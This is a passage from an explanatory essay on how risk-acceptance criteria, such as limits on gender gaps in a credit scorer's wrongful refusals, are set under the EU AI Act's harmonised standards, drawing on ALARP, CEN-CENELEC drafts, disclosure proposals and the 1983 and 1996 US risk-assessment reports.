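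Suppose the credit company could spend €200,000 a year to add data on rent payments, which would reduce the gap from five points to three and allow 400 more creditworthy women to get loans each year. The measure would cost €500 for each wrongful refusal it prevented. ALARP would require the company to adopt it unless €500 was grossly disproportionate to the value of preventing one wrongful refusal. That is easier to judge than whether a five-point gap is "acceptable", and a supervisor could compare several companies' answers. But someone still has to decide how much preventing a wrongful refusal is worth, and the company has an interest in a low figure because it would pay for the measure.

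### The standards in late 2026

The legislators had hoped the standards would be ready before the duties applied. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, cites the delay in preparing them as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. It moved the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. According to *AI governance*, a guide by the software company WunderGraph, the Commission had wanted the duties to begin only when standards or other support were ready, but Parliament and the Council fixed the dates regardless. The credit company will therefore have to set its criteria by December 2027, even if there is still no standard on risk.

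The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Providers who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Such a system sets out procedures and responsibilities, for example who checks the monitoring data and who may withdraw a faulty program. Following the standard doesn't create a presumption that a provider's residual risk is acceptable under Article 9.

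The risk standard is further behind. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN submitted the draft to its national members for comment in May 2026, and the German consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027. The committee may still change the draft, but it would be surprising if, after the consultation, it added a list of acceptable risk levels for every use. The draft on bias was also still in preparation, with an English edition dated November 2026. *Standardised bias?* points out that two earlier European documents related to bias are technical recommendations or specifications, not standards.

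To save time, CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure in October 2025. If national members support a draft in the consultation, the organisations may publish it without the usual final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee will then deal with comments from the consultation in the next version. The organisations call the measure exceptional and temporary. But if a consumer group comments that a draft gives companies too much freedom to set their own limits, its comment may not affect the first version companies use.

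### The objection to technical committees

Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the problem of legitimacy in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), soon after the Commission proposed the Act. They argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in standardisation. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, but they have far less money and staff for technical meetings than large companies, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the resulting standards. If a standard fixed the credit scorer's gap at three points, women who thought this unfair couldn't vote out the people who chose it.

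Later events support part of this criticism. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the accelerated procedure included a request for small drafting groups of already active experts. This probably speeds up drafting, but a tenants' association or debt advice service that has just learned about the standard will find it harder to join. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness.

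The draft risk standard partly avoids the objection by not setting levels of acceptable risk. But that leaves the decision to the provider, which is no more accountable to the women it scores than the committee was. The provider also has a financial interest in the outcome, and committee members at least have to persuade each other.

*Article 41* of the Act lets the European Commission write "common specifications" itself if, among other reasons, the standards are late or insufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights. Systems that follow the specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow the standards. The Commission can write specifications only if no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements has appeared in the Official Journal and none is expected within a reasonable period, so it has to spot a weak treatment of rights before it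 approves a standard. It would also have to consult an advisory forum and follow a procedure that involves the member states. This would give the choice a better democratic basis than a private committee can, though Parliament would still not vote on it.

### Requiring disclosure instead

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose a different division of labour in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). They consider three ways standards bodies could handle hard ethical questions.

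A committee could answer the questions itself, which raises the objection about legitimacy. Or it could look for an existing consensus and write that down, as they found one major standards organisation had usually done. They argue that where there is no real consensus, this creates a false sense of safety and leaves developers or users to decide what fairness requires. The draft seems open to this criticism because it appeals to "the current values of society" and sets no levels.

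The three researchers prefer a standard that requires "ethical disclosure by default". It would set minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to decide can do so locally, with the relevant information. A provider could no longer choose to run only the test that makes its product look best.

The credit company might have to publish the gaps in wrongful refusals and approval rates, the sample size for each, its three-point limit and its reasons for choosing it. A bank could then decide whether to buy the program, a women's organisation could argue for a limit of two points, and a supervisor could ask why a competitor has a limit of one. Much of this material would already exist, because the draft risk standard requires companies to establish criteria and keep a risk management file. But the Act doesn't generally require companies to publish such files,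 so applicants might have no way to see the limit and dispute it.

As New York's experience showed, disclosure helps only if the figures appear and somebody with power acts on them. The Act is better placed because European supervisors can demand documents and order corrections. It is harder to decide who the local decision-makers are when a company sells the same scorer in 27 countries. If Spanish authorities accept a gap of five points and Danish ones accept two, the company may need two versions of its program. Avoiding such differences is one of the main reasons the EU has harmonised standards, but if every country has to accept the same gap, the decision is no longer local.

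A disclosure standard would also contain value judgements. Someone must decide which groups to compare and which harms to report, and companies will tend to focus on the figures they have to publish. These judgements are smaller than setting a limit for all of Europe, but the committee making them should expect the same questions about its authority.

### The case for leaving it to experts

The usual reply is that legislators couldn't do this work themselves. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes the high-risk requirements as deliberately abstract, with technical standards making them more prescriptive. European product safety law has long worked this way: the law sets the essential requirements, and industry experts draft voluntary standards for meeting them. If legislators wrote the tests into the Act, they would need different ones for credit scorers, exam software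 and surgical robots, and would have to amend the law whenever a better test appeared. Even modest amendments seem to take a lot of effort, judging by the Omnibus, which mainly changes dates and procedures.

Expertise also makes a difference to the people the law protects. A member of parliament might propose a limit of three points without realising that, with 500 people in each group, chance alone would cause a breach about every nine years. A statistician would notice this at once. The committees are also open to some groups outside industry. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

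This is a strong argument for letting experts design the test, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much unfairness is acceptable, since that is a value judgement. A standard could instead include a table of the false alarms and missed violations that each limit would produce, and elected or publicly accountable bodies could choose the limit for the most important uses. Financial supervisors could do this for credit scoring, since they already oversee banks and could revise a limit without a new law. They would need to consult the public, and some would no doubt prefer not to be responsible for setting the limit.

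### An older attempt to separate the facts from the decision

American regulators of toxic chemicals faced the same problem in the early 1980s. Critics suspected that agencies were adjusting their science to fit the decisions they wanted to make. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advised the federal government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report recommended a clear conceptual distinction between *risk assessment*, estimating how likely and serious a harm is, and *risk management*, deciding what to do about it in view of costs, politics and people's values.

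The committee divided assessment into four parts. Scientists find out whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm increases with the dose, how much of it people are exposed to, and what this implies for the population. Managers then decide whether to ban it. The committee did not want to move assessment to a separate organisation, because the two groups need to talk. It also admitted that assessment involves choices the science can't settle, such as how to extrapolate from high doses in animals to low doses in people. It recommended written guidelines for these choices that would apply to every substance, so that nobody could pick whichever method was convenient in each case.

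The draft European standard has a similar structure, with one clause on analysing risks and another on evaluating them against the criteria. In the 1983 report's terms, the gap of five points belongs to assessment and the limit of three to management. The distinction helps the credit company's staff see that the expense of reducing the gap is no reason to report a smaller one. But under the AI Act, the same company does both the assessment and the management. A common rule for samples of repaid loans, like the 1983 guidelines, would at least prevent it from choosing whichever method gives the smallest gap.

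In 1996 the Council revised this picture in *Understanding Risk*. Under the earlier model, the public and decision-makers responded to a finished assessment. The new report argued that this was often too late, because a technically excellent assessment can still answer a question that the people at risk don't consider the most important. It recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation, in which interested and affected people help define the problem, choose which harms to study and discuss what the results mean. Scientists would still do the analysis, and the report did not suggest that they adjust their findings to suit anyone.

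The credit company's monitor illustrates the difference. It compares people who applied for loans, so it misses women who never apply because friends with similar jobs were refused. It also misses women who get a loan but pay a higher interest rate than they should. A debt adviser could have mentioned both problems before the company chose its measure. Once the measure was chosen, the company could lower the limit from three points to zero without helping any of these women.

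The draft risk standard partly follows the 1996 approach. Its definitions describe consultation as useful for taking different views into account when companies define their acceptability criteria, and mention charities and advocacy groups that can represent the people affected. To check that this happens in time, a supervisor could ask the credit company when it first showed its list of hazards to such a group, and compare that with the date it fixed the limit.
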